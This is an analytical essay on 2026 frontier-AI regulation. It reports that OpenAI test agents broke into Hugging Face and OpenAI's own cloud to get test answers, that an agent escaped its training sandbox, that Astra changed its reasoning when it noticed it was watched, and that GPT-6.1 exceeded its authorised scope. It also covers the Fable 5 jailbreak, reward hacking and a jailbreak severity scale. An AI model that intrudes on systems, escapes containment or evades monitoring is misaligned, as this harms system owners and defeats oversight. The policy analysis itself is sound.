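In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model with tools that let it carry out long tasks by itself. The agents were apparently looking for the answers to the test, which measured hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* and OpenAI (2026) give the following sequence of events.

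| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, but staff decide not to stop the test |
| 9 to 13 July | The agents carry out the attack, including about two and a half days inside Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | Agents begin an intrusion that gives them administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems |
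| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models attacked Hugging Face |

About eight weeks passed between the first observation and the announcement. In that time, according to Axios, the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Inside OpenAI they read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys.

Hugging Face could see that it was being attacked, but identifying the attacker took longer. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI learned that it was responsible. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some access credentials and found that it had already done so. OpenAI says its own security team discovered the unusual activity, but California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI did not detect the attack itself, according to Centrum.cz's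 *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*.

The main attacker was an internal research prototype that OpenAI says it never intended to release, but the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes an experimental model that OpenAI "released". If OpenAI is right, even a perfect check at release would not have stopped this model, because the harm happened while the company was still testing it.

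Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests before release. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations, in incidents dating back to April. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the company found a fourth case in September. Later that month, Mills (2026) reported on the scale of the investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic in *Scoop: Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*. Many of those incidents may be trivial, but the number suggests that the companies had not been closely tracking what their models did.

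Training runs can go wrong in the same way. California alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent escaped its test environment during training and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring reportedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

### What the public learned, and from whom

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July in the Hugging Face attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). For the warnings in May and June and the intrusion of 19 July, the public depends mainly on OpenAI's own report. The report is candid, and in it OpenAI admits that earlier signals could have led to an earlier response.

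California sued OpenAI on 16 November. IBTimes UK reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 cases. No court has tested these claims, and the figure of 80 is not a count of successful attacks. Inc. Russia's report on the lawsuit adds that OpenAI allegedly notified dozens of organisations of intrusions, most of which had not become public.

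This supports Casper and his co-authors on the point that matters most for a permissive rule, that regulators cannot wait for evidence of harm if the companies have most of it and can choose what to publish. OpenAI has since started a pilot programme that gives outside researchers access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. According to Inc. Russia, one of these groups, Apollo Research, may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can still withhold material.

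A reporting law helps only if it covers the right events. California's SB 53 treats the loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which injured nobody, might not qualify.

### The milder reading

One can also see the Hugging Face attack as a permissive system working as intended. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests, and reported no effect on its customers' other models and data. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously, as Fortune (2026) reported in July. Centrum.cz reports that the company's security team spent two weeks dealing with the consequences, a real but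 modest burden.

OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the prototype, told a software supplier about the flaws its models had found, and tightened its test environments. It rejects California's account and objects that the suit singles out one company for an industry-wide problem. Developers and regulators also learned things from the attack about containment that a theoretical risk assessment might have missed. A supporter of permissive rules could fairly say that early, limited failures like this one are the best evidence on which to base later rules.

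The harm was limited, but not because of any safeguard at OpenAI. The agents were trying to get the answers to a test, and with another goal they might have done much more damage. The technology company they attacked had its own security staff and AI tools. A small hospital might not have noticed the attack for months. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting flaws in their environment. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI called the attack a failure of alignment (making models behave as intended) as much as of security.

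A series of small incidents is also weak evidence about large ones. Suppose 80 independent losses of control occurred and none was catastrophic. By the rule of three, as many as 1 in 27 such incidents could still be catastrophic. The true share may be far lower, but 80 mild cases are too few to establish that.

### Harm that no court can make good

Liability is meant to give developers a reason to be careful before anything goes wrong. It suits harms like Hugging Face's, which have an identifiable victim, a known cause and a defendant who can easily pay. But the penalties may be small. California is asking for $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, which would hardly deter a company of that size. The court could count many more violations, and California also wants an order forcing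 OpenAI to change its practices, which may matter more than the money.

Liability fails for the largest harms even if courts work perfectly. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, and its developer is worth $1 trillion. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the developer expects to pay at most $10 billion, because it can't lose more than it has. If it expects to earn $20 billion from the model, releasing it is profitable, even though others would bear at least $90 billion of the expected damage. Compulsory insurance could make more money available, but insurers have been trying to exclude AI from their policies, and no payment would compensate people who had died.

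Developers also escape liability when victims cannot prove who caused the harm. If victims can trace only a quarter of the damage to its source, developers will expect to pay for only a quarter of it. A court could in principle correct this by awarding four times the damage in the cases that victims do prove. This works for moderate losses, but a developer cannot pay four times a loss that already exceeds everything it owns.

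Open weights make such a case even harder to prove. One person might train Kestrel to stop refusing requests, another might connect that version to hacking tools, and a criminal might then use it. The hospital's lawyers would have to show which model the criminal used and persuade a court that the original developer should be liable for what the others did. The people most directly responsible might be anonymous or have no money.

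### Weights that nobody can recall

OpenAI could shut down its prototype because it controlled the weights. Developers who lose that control rarely regain it. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and somebody posted them on a public forum about a week later. Meta sent takedown requests, but many people already had the files. In 2024 Runway removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its page on Hugging Face, but users could still download copies that others had uploaded.

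A published model can also become more dangerous as people keep training it and connecting it to better tools. Suppose somebody discovers after a year that Kestrel can break into nine of ten practice networks, not four. If the developer hosts the model, it can tighten the filters that afternoon, but if it has published the weights, it can do little more than warn the hospitals. A regulator could order websites to remove the files, which would stop some casual users but not a criminal who already has a copy. Early discovery would let the hospitals start their repairs sooner, but it would not end the attacks.

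If people can already download an equally capable model, releasing another adds little harm, and withholding it deprives defenders of a useful tool. Hugging Face, for example, used open-source models to investigate the July attack. The inability to recall a model matters most for the first open-weight model with a new dangerous ability, when nobody has yet seen what the public will do with it.

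## Decisions on single models that tests did not settle

Class bans and permissive rules apply to many models at once. Since 2025, several companies and the United States government have also had to decide what to do about particular models on worrying but inconclusive evidence. The companies mostly released their models with extra safeguards. The government went further in June 2026, when a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide.

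### Companies that could not rule out danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. Its policy required them only for a model that could substantially help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or similar weapons. Anthropic applied them because its tests could no longer clearly rule out this ability, as they had for earlier models, although it had not found that Opus 4 had the ability.

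OpenAI reasoned the same way two months later. Its internal Preparedness Framework requires strong safeguards before it releases any model with "High" capability in areas such as biology or hacking. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks, as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe harm. In February 2026 it took the same precaution with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, by treating it as High in hacking.

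Companies that decide this way add safeguards unless tests rule out a dangerous ability, instead of waiting, as is usual, for tests to find one. This is reasonable because adding safeguards to a safe model loses little of its benefit. Suppose the safeguards lose 5% of a safe model's benefit and prevent 80% of a dangerous model's harm, and that this harm is 10 times as large as the benefit (H = 10B). Adding safeguards is then better than releasing the model without them once the chance of danger exceeds about 0.6%, and better than blocking the model until the chance reaches about 32%. Because this range is so wide, a company can be very unsure how likely danger is and still choose correctly.

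OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra at the next level of its framework, "Critical", which calls for safeguards during development as well as before release. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra's hacking ability, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet tighter controls. It made the classification on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later. Because of the classification, the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities.

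Other tests of Astra gave mixed results. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that Astra misbehaved in 3.4% of cases in one of OpenAI's internal safety tests, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But when OpenAI tested whether Astra could evade oversight, it found the model's written reasoning harder to monitor. Astra began to recognise when testers were watching and changed its explanations accordingly, so the lower rate is less reassuring than it looks.

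OpenAI was stricter with GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that the company had shelved its public release, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Filters that block dangerous requests offer some protection against malicious users, but they help much less if a model oversteps its limits during a harmless task for an honest user. This may explain why OpenAI released Astra but not its successor.

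In each case, the company judged its own model against a threshold it had written. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that many of the companies' safety concerns are genuine, but that cheaper rivals also threaten their business. Shelving a finished model is better evidence of sincerity than issuing a warning, because the company gives up sales.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

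Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at hacking than almost any human expert. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the general public with many more safeguards. The most important were classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Nobody claimed that the underlying model was too weak to be dangerous, so the case for releasing Fable 5 depended on its safeguards.

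*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from interviews with more than half a dozen people involved. Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. He did, but added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

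The next day, officials demanded that Anthropic fix the problem or withdraw the model. At 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

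On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The legal basis for the export controls was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had long held that using software over the internet is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from every country. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June. But export controls were practical for the government because it could impose them within a day by a private letter to one company.

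### The evidence on each side

The government said little about its reasons. Just Security pointed out at the time that the government had published neither the order nor the grounds for it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, gave the fullest explanation on the record in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he replied that such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department. In his 30 June announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick referred to the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, implying that the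 risks had fallen, but he did not indicate how large they had been.

An unnamed official told Politico that the National Security Agency (NSA) had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one person who said the government also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. According to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, Anthropic replied that officials had never mentioned this in their talks.

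Anthropic gave its side in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The jailbreak had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to less capable models, several of them found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and models from OpenAI and Moonshot. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed nothing beyond routine defensive work.

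Anthropic had an interest in this result, but anyone with Amazon's report could check it by repeating the tests. Anthropic's account became less favourable to the company over time. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published on the night of the order, mentioned only minor vulnerabilities that were already known, not the exploit code.

Even if the result is right, it covers only what Amazon's researchers got out of the model. Their examples are a lower bound on what the jailbreak could do, just as a test score is a lower bound on a model's ability. A more skilled attacker might have used the jailbreak to get something weaker models couldn't produce. Anthropic denies that this was possible, but outsiders can't check.

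The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic received. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* describes about 24 hours of attempts to persuade the company to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government gave the company 90 minutes and had shown no sign of concern before then. An official told Axios that the administration had previously asked Anthropic to pause the release, according to RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026). But AI Central's *Investor and Informant* reports that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection.

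| Claim | Who makes it | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report | Anthropic | Independent tests of those models |
| The NSA verified Amazon's findings | An unnamed official | The NSA's analysis |
| A China-linked group had access | One unnamed source; Anthropic disputes it | Records of who used the models |
| The revised safeguards block the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases | Anthropic | Independent tests of the classifier |
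| CAISI considers the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong | Anthropic | A statement from CAISI |

CAISI's reported view is striking because Kessler had named CAISI as the place where the department assesses models. If Anthropic is right, the government's own testers thought highly even of the safeguards that Fable 5 had when the order arrived. This doesn't necessarily contradict the order, because safeguards can be the strongest in the industry and still be too weak for a model with exceptional hacking ability.

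*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), released in late July by the research organisation FAR.AI, independently estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or computer attacks. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, one that unblocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour, for less than an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. This supports Anthropic's claim that its safeguards were unusually strong, but Fable 5 had its new classifier by then, so the result is weak evidence about the version that the government stopped.

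### What the new classifier cost

Anthropic secured Fable 5's return partly by training a classifier to recognise the reported jailbreak. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. These requests then go to the weaker Opus 4.8, and the user is notified. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports user complaints about more restricted coding and refusals of basic biology questions.

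Fable's classifiers already blocked many requests that Anthropic thought were probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. A wider margin catches more attacks that resemble ordinary work, but it also blocks more ordinary work. Anthropic did not publish how many more harmless requests the new classifier blocks, and even a small rate could matter. If 100 of a million coding requests used the jailbreak, and the classifier blocked 99 of those and 1% of the rest, it would block about 10,000 harmless requests, or roughly 100 for each attack it stopped.

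That might still be a good trade. A programmer whose request goes to Opus 4.8 gets a somewhat worse answer to that request, while a programmer without access to Fable 5 loses it for every task. The classifier produces many small false positives, but it was added so that the government would end a much larger one, the block on the whole model.

### Would the same standard stop every release?

On the night of the order, Anthropic argued that an industry-wide policy of withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by the leading developers. The argument depends on every model having some narrow jailbreak and on the government treating any such jailbreak as grounds for withdrawal.

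The first assumption is well supported. According to Herrera and Nolan, many security experts agree that all current models can be jailbroken in some way and that nobody knows a complete fix. In FAR.AI's figures, the two strongest models resisted jailbreaking, but those figures concern reliable and universal jailbreaks, which are harder to find than narrow ones.

The second is much less certain because the government never published a standard. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials demanded safeguards nobody could bypass, which would support Anthropic's reading. Yet the government later accepted safeguards that, by Anthropic's figure, sometimes fail to stop the known jailbreak. If 1% of attempts got through, someone who tried a few hundred times would very probably succeed. Anthropic says the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker, but a standard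 of perfect resistance would have ruled out even those. The administration also approved the broad launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in early July.

Officials may have meant to apply a narrower standard, withdrawing a model only if a jailbreak unlocked hacking abilities that no other available model had. This standard would not have affected older models, since they are less useful to an attacker even without safeguards. It would put each new model that was the best at hacking at risk of withdrawal, because that model would have abilities that others lack and would probably have jailbreaks too. But most narrow jailbreaks may not unlock those abilities, in which case the government could not act.

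Anthropic's argument is therefore sound against a rule that any jailbreak justifies withdrawal, but not against every rule the government might have applied. Under the narrower standard, the case for withdrawal depends on whether Fable 5 gave attackers something they could not get from weaker models.

### A proposed scale for jailbreaks

AI developers had no agreed way to grade the severity of a jailbreak, so neither Anthropic nor the government could appeal to a common standard. Software security has long had rating systems for ordinary vulnerabilities. After the dispute, Anthropic began to draft something similar with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It proposed four criteria:

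- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- breadth, or how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker can learn the technique

In the early draft that Anthropic published, assessors score each criterion and add the scores to reach one of five Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the final level if the formula seems to understate the risk, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they assign CJS-0 without going further.

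Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw just before then would have been severe, but one that does so today scores zero because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

Anthropic says weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, which would mean the jailbreak added no capability and belongs at CJS-0. The score would be higher if the government was right that the jailbreak opened up dangerous new abilities. Scoring it therefore requires knowing whether weaker models could do the same things, which the scale can't settle. Officials could have asked CAISI to run the same tasks on several older models before sending the letter, although that might have taken more than a day.

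Anthropic led the drafting of the scale, which favours its position in the dispute. One weakness, which matters for any rule based on marginal risk, is that assessors compare a jailbroken model with whatever attackers can already use, and each new release raises that baseline. If five releases in a row each make attackers 20% more effective than the last, every jailbreak may look minor, but together the five make attackers about 2.5 times as effective.

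A scale is also useful only if people report the jailbreaks they find. Anthropic now invites researchers to submit hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes the programme as unusually open but narrow, and finds that most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes entirely.

### Whether the suspension was a false positive

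The available evidence on Fable 5 leans towards a false positive. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is specific and can be checked, whereas the government has offered only general statements and anonymous claims. But a company can present its evidence more freely than an intelligence agency can, so the government's case may look weaker to the public than it is.

The jailbreak revealed almost nothing new about Mythos 5, because it got past safeguards that Fable 5 had and Mythos 5 largely lacked. If the government had a good reason to stop Mythos 5, it must have concerned the model's users. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 trusted users that the administration had approved. Officials suspected that one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications firm, had ties to China. The NSA was already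 pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. Even if the concern was justified, removing one firm would have harmed the other users much less than a general suspension.

Independent researchers could help settle the question by repeating Amazon's work on the original version of Fable 5 to find out the most that a skilled attacker could do with the jailbreak, then giving the same tasks to models that were already public in June. Usage records might also show whether anyone used the jailbreak for an attack between 9 and 12 June. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep Fable 5 data for 30 days, so some of those records may already be gone. A lack of attacks since July would prove little, because the new classifier has changed the product.

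The suspension could also have been reasonable even if the model turned out to be safe. If officials thought that H was 10 times B, a 9% chance of danger was enough to justify blocking the model. The suspension's short length doesn't change that figure if harm builds up evenly, because an 18-day suspension gives up about a twentieth of a year's benefit and prevents about a twentieth of a year's harm. Suspension is most valuable when the next few days are unusually dangerous, for instance because criminals may have learned of a jailbreak that the developer needs two weeks to close. The government has not published evidence that this was the case.

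The lost benefit is also hard to estimate. Most Fable 5 users could switch to Opus 4.8 or another company's model, but the partners who used Mythos 5 to repair critical systems had no equally good substitute for two weeks. The order may also have done longer-term harm. AI Central reports that the Chinese company Zhipu announced a large open-weight model within a day of the order and presented the episode as proof that foreign customers cannot rely on American models. Zhipu must have trained the model well before the order, but customers who switched to it chose a model that no government can recall.

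### A voluntary system that works like a licence

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that relied on voluntary cooperation. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), it was a weaker version of a draft he had refused to sign in May. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that it gave the Treasury and two security agencies 60 days to design classified tests of hacking ability. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order ruled out using these provisions to create mandatory licensing.

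The system soon began to seem less voluntary. On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's procedure.

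The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing without a law, with the president deciding what standards a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public gets it. The think tank, which is critical of the administration, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but worries mainly that a government acting in secret could favour some companies and punish others. It notes that Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon, which had named it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models.

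The description fits the events of June and July fairly well. A developer that has seen a competitor lose its best product within hours will probably agree to a request, even if the executive order allows it to refuse. But OpenAI had no legal duty to ask for approval, and it called the limited preview a short-term step. In one respect, the arrangement was worse for developers than a formal licence, because licence applicants usually know the criteria, the deadline and how to appeal.

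Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the administration finished its testing framework in August but did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or the starting date. The administration had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass and attackers might learn from them, but that doesn't justify keeping the deadlines or the right of appeal secret.

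In November two members of the House introduced a bill that would require government reviews before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Late that month, Tam noted in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that Congress had not yet passed any of the bills with mandatory requirements. The Democrats won large majorities in the November elections, which improves the chances of a binding law. But Trump opposes binding rules, and Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, while the Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate.

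## Rules that combine size filters, tests and duties on developers

Most people drafting rules for frontier models in 2026 combine an easily applied size filter with tests of the models it selects and duties on the companies that build them, and few want simply to ban or permit the models. Each combination reduces some errors, either by using more information or by giving the decision to somebody better placed to make it.

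| Design | What goes in | Who decides | Error it mainly reduces | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage review | Training compute, then test results | Regulator or evaluator | Blocking safe small models | Dangerous models that either stage misses |
| If-then commitments | Tests for a specified ability | Usually the developer | Precautions on models that lack the ability | Abilities that the tests miss |
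| Approval before release | The developer's case for safety | Regulator | Releasing dangerous models on weak evidence | Safe models whose developers can't prove it |
| Coverage by developer | Revenue and spending | Legislature, by setting the amounts | Missing small models from large companies | Dangerous models from small or new companies |
| Staged release | Experience with a few users | Developer or regulator | Wide release of a model with faults that show early | Misuse that early customers would never attempt |
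| Independent audit | The company's records and staff | Auditor reports, regulator acts | Harm from companies that break their own rules | Harm that those rules permit |

### How the misses of two stages combine

In a two-stage review, the regulator applies a size filter to every model and then thoroughly tests the few above the line. If the filter catches a fraction f of the dangerous models, and the test catches a fraction t of those that reach it, the share that gets through the whole review is

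1 − f × t.

If the size filter catches 90% of dangerous models (f) and the test detects 80% of those it is applied to (t), the review catches 72% of dangerous models and misses 28%. That is worse than either stage alone, since the filter misses 10% and the test 20%. Even with a perfect test, the review would still miss the 10% that the filter lets through.

Adding a filter therefore catches more dangerous models than testing every model only if the regulator spends the savings on a better test. Suppose the regulator could either give all 100 models a test that catches 80% of dangerous ones, or test only the 20 largest and spend five times as much on each. If the filter catches 90% of dangerous models, the better test has to catch more than 0.8 / 0.9, or 89%, of the dangerous models it is given. If the filter misses one dangerous model in three, the better test would have to catch 120%, which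 is impossible. The filter might still be worth having because it blocks fewer safe models and costs less.

The value of t must also come from models above the size threshold, because they may be better than smaller models at recognising a test. If the test catches only 60% of the dangerous models above the threshold, the review misses 46% of all dangerous models.

The EU's rules already work roughly like this, but nobody can calculate f or t for them without knowing which models are dangerous. The closest U.S. equivalent is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July. It applies a compute threshold, then sorts developers by revenue and spending. Only the largest would need a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their precautions are adequate.

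The bill's definition of "adequate" is close to the break-even rule. A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The outside organisations would make the estimates, and would have to submit their proposed methods when they apply for a licence. The official who grants the licences would therefore have to decide which tests are good enough, but there is currently no agreed standard for this.

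### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take precautions if a model has a specified ability. For example, Kestrel's developer might promise to sell a model only to vetted customers if the model can break into half of a set of practice networks.

Because Kestrel broke into only four out of ten networks, its developer could sell it to anyone, even if better prompting would have raised the score to nine. The developer could leave a margin for error by setting the trigger at three networks, but would then restrict more harmless models. An if-then commitment blocks far fewer models than a ban, but it depends on tests, and a ban was attractive because those tests are weak.

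Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. If the safeguards were not ready before a model reached the next level, Anthropic would pause development and deployment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, which influenced the laws of California, New York and the EU.

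### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped the pledge. The company kept its existing safeguards but turned some of the stronger ones it had planned, such as protecting model weights against theft by governments, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic would adopt stronger measures if competitors did or if it had a clear lead.

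Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that would have let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

Version 3.0 also changed a trigger. The old policy required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. A company can therefore weaken an if-then commitment by changing either the condition or the duty that follows from it.

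Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, defended it in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. His most important argument is that the evidence about danger is inconclusive. Anthropic tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out danger. More than nine months later, despite a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this a "grey zone" and expects companies to remain in it for a long time. He thinks a company that paused alone in this situation would probably seem to be raising a false alarm.

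He also argues that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement. The company's leaders thought its models might well reach the next thresholds within two years. As most people understood the policy, Anthropic would then have to protect the models' weights from state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without a pause, possibly for years, or restrictions with a similar effect. The people assessing a model therefore knew that declaring a threshold crossed could halt much of the company's work.

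The third argument is that one company's pause achieves little if its competitors continue. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that promises by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Suppose Kestrel's developer pauses for a year, but a rival will release an equally capable model in two months. The developer loses a year's sales and prevents only two months of attacks, because criminals can switch to the rival's model. If the rival reasons the same way, neither company pauses, although together they could have prevented a full year of attacks.

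This is a good argument for a rule that binds every company rather than for relying on voluntary promises. Williams and Freund similarly argue that, by its own logic, Anthropic should have been pressing harder for regulation.

They first reacted negatively to version 3.0, mainly because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying the Risk Reports that Anthropic promised to publish every three to six months. These assess the overall risk, including from some models used only inside the company, and explain why Anthropic decided to proceed. But Anthropic still decides what to redact, and outsiders review the reports only in narrow circumstances. Disclosing an unacceptable risk in a report would also attract much less attention than a pause.

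Others were harsher. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses how far the company broke its promises in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote that he had been right to call the policy empty. In the discussion of Mowshowitz's post, one reader wanted to give Yudkowsky credit for that prediction but asked where he had made it.

Some evidence suggests that the policy had an effect. Karnofsky credits it with making Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons, because the work needed cooperation from many departments with other priorities. He is unsure whether it was worth the effort. Fable 5 withstood every attack in FAR.AI's July tests, which supports his claim that the models became harder to jailbreak but doesn't show that the policy was the cause. In November, nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic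 delayed its latest model to strengthen its safeguards. The company is therefore still willing to delay a model, but without the pledge, outsiders have less reason to expect it to do so.

### Making developers prove that a model is safe

An approval rule forbids release until the developer has shown that its model is safe enough. The usual way to show this is a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For Kestrel, the main claim might be that selling it to twenty hospitals will not help criminals attack them. The developer could support this with three smaller claims:

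- only the hospitals' security staff can use the model
- the filters stop it from attacking outside networks
- the developer would notice misuse within an hour

If the case needs all three claims to be true, and each has an independent 95% chance of being true, there is a 14% chance that at least one is false. Suppose a fifth of the models with such a flaw in their case would do serious harm. The chance of harm is then about 2.9%, just below the 3% at which the regulator should refuse the release if H is 32B. A case can therefore look strong at every step and still only just justify approval. The chance of harm is lower if the safeguards back one another up, so that harm occurs only when all three fail.

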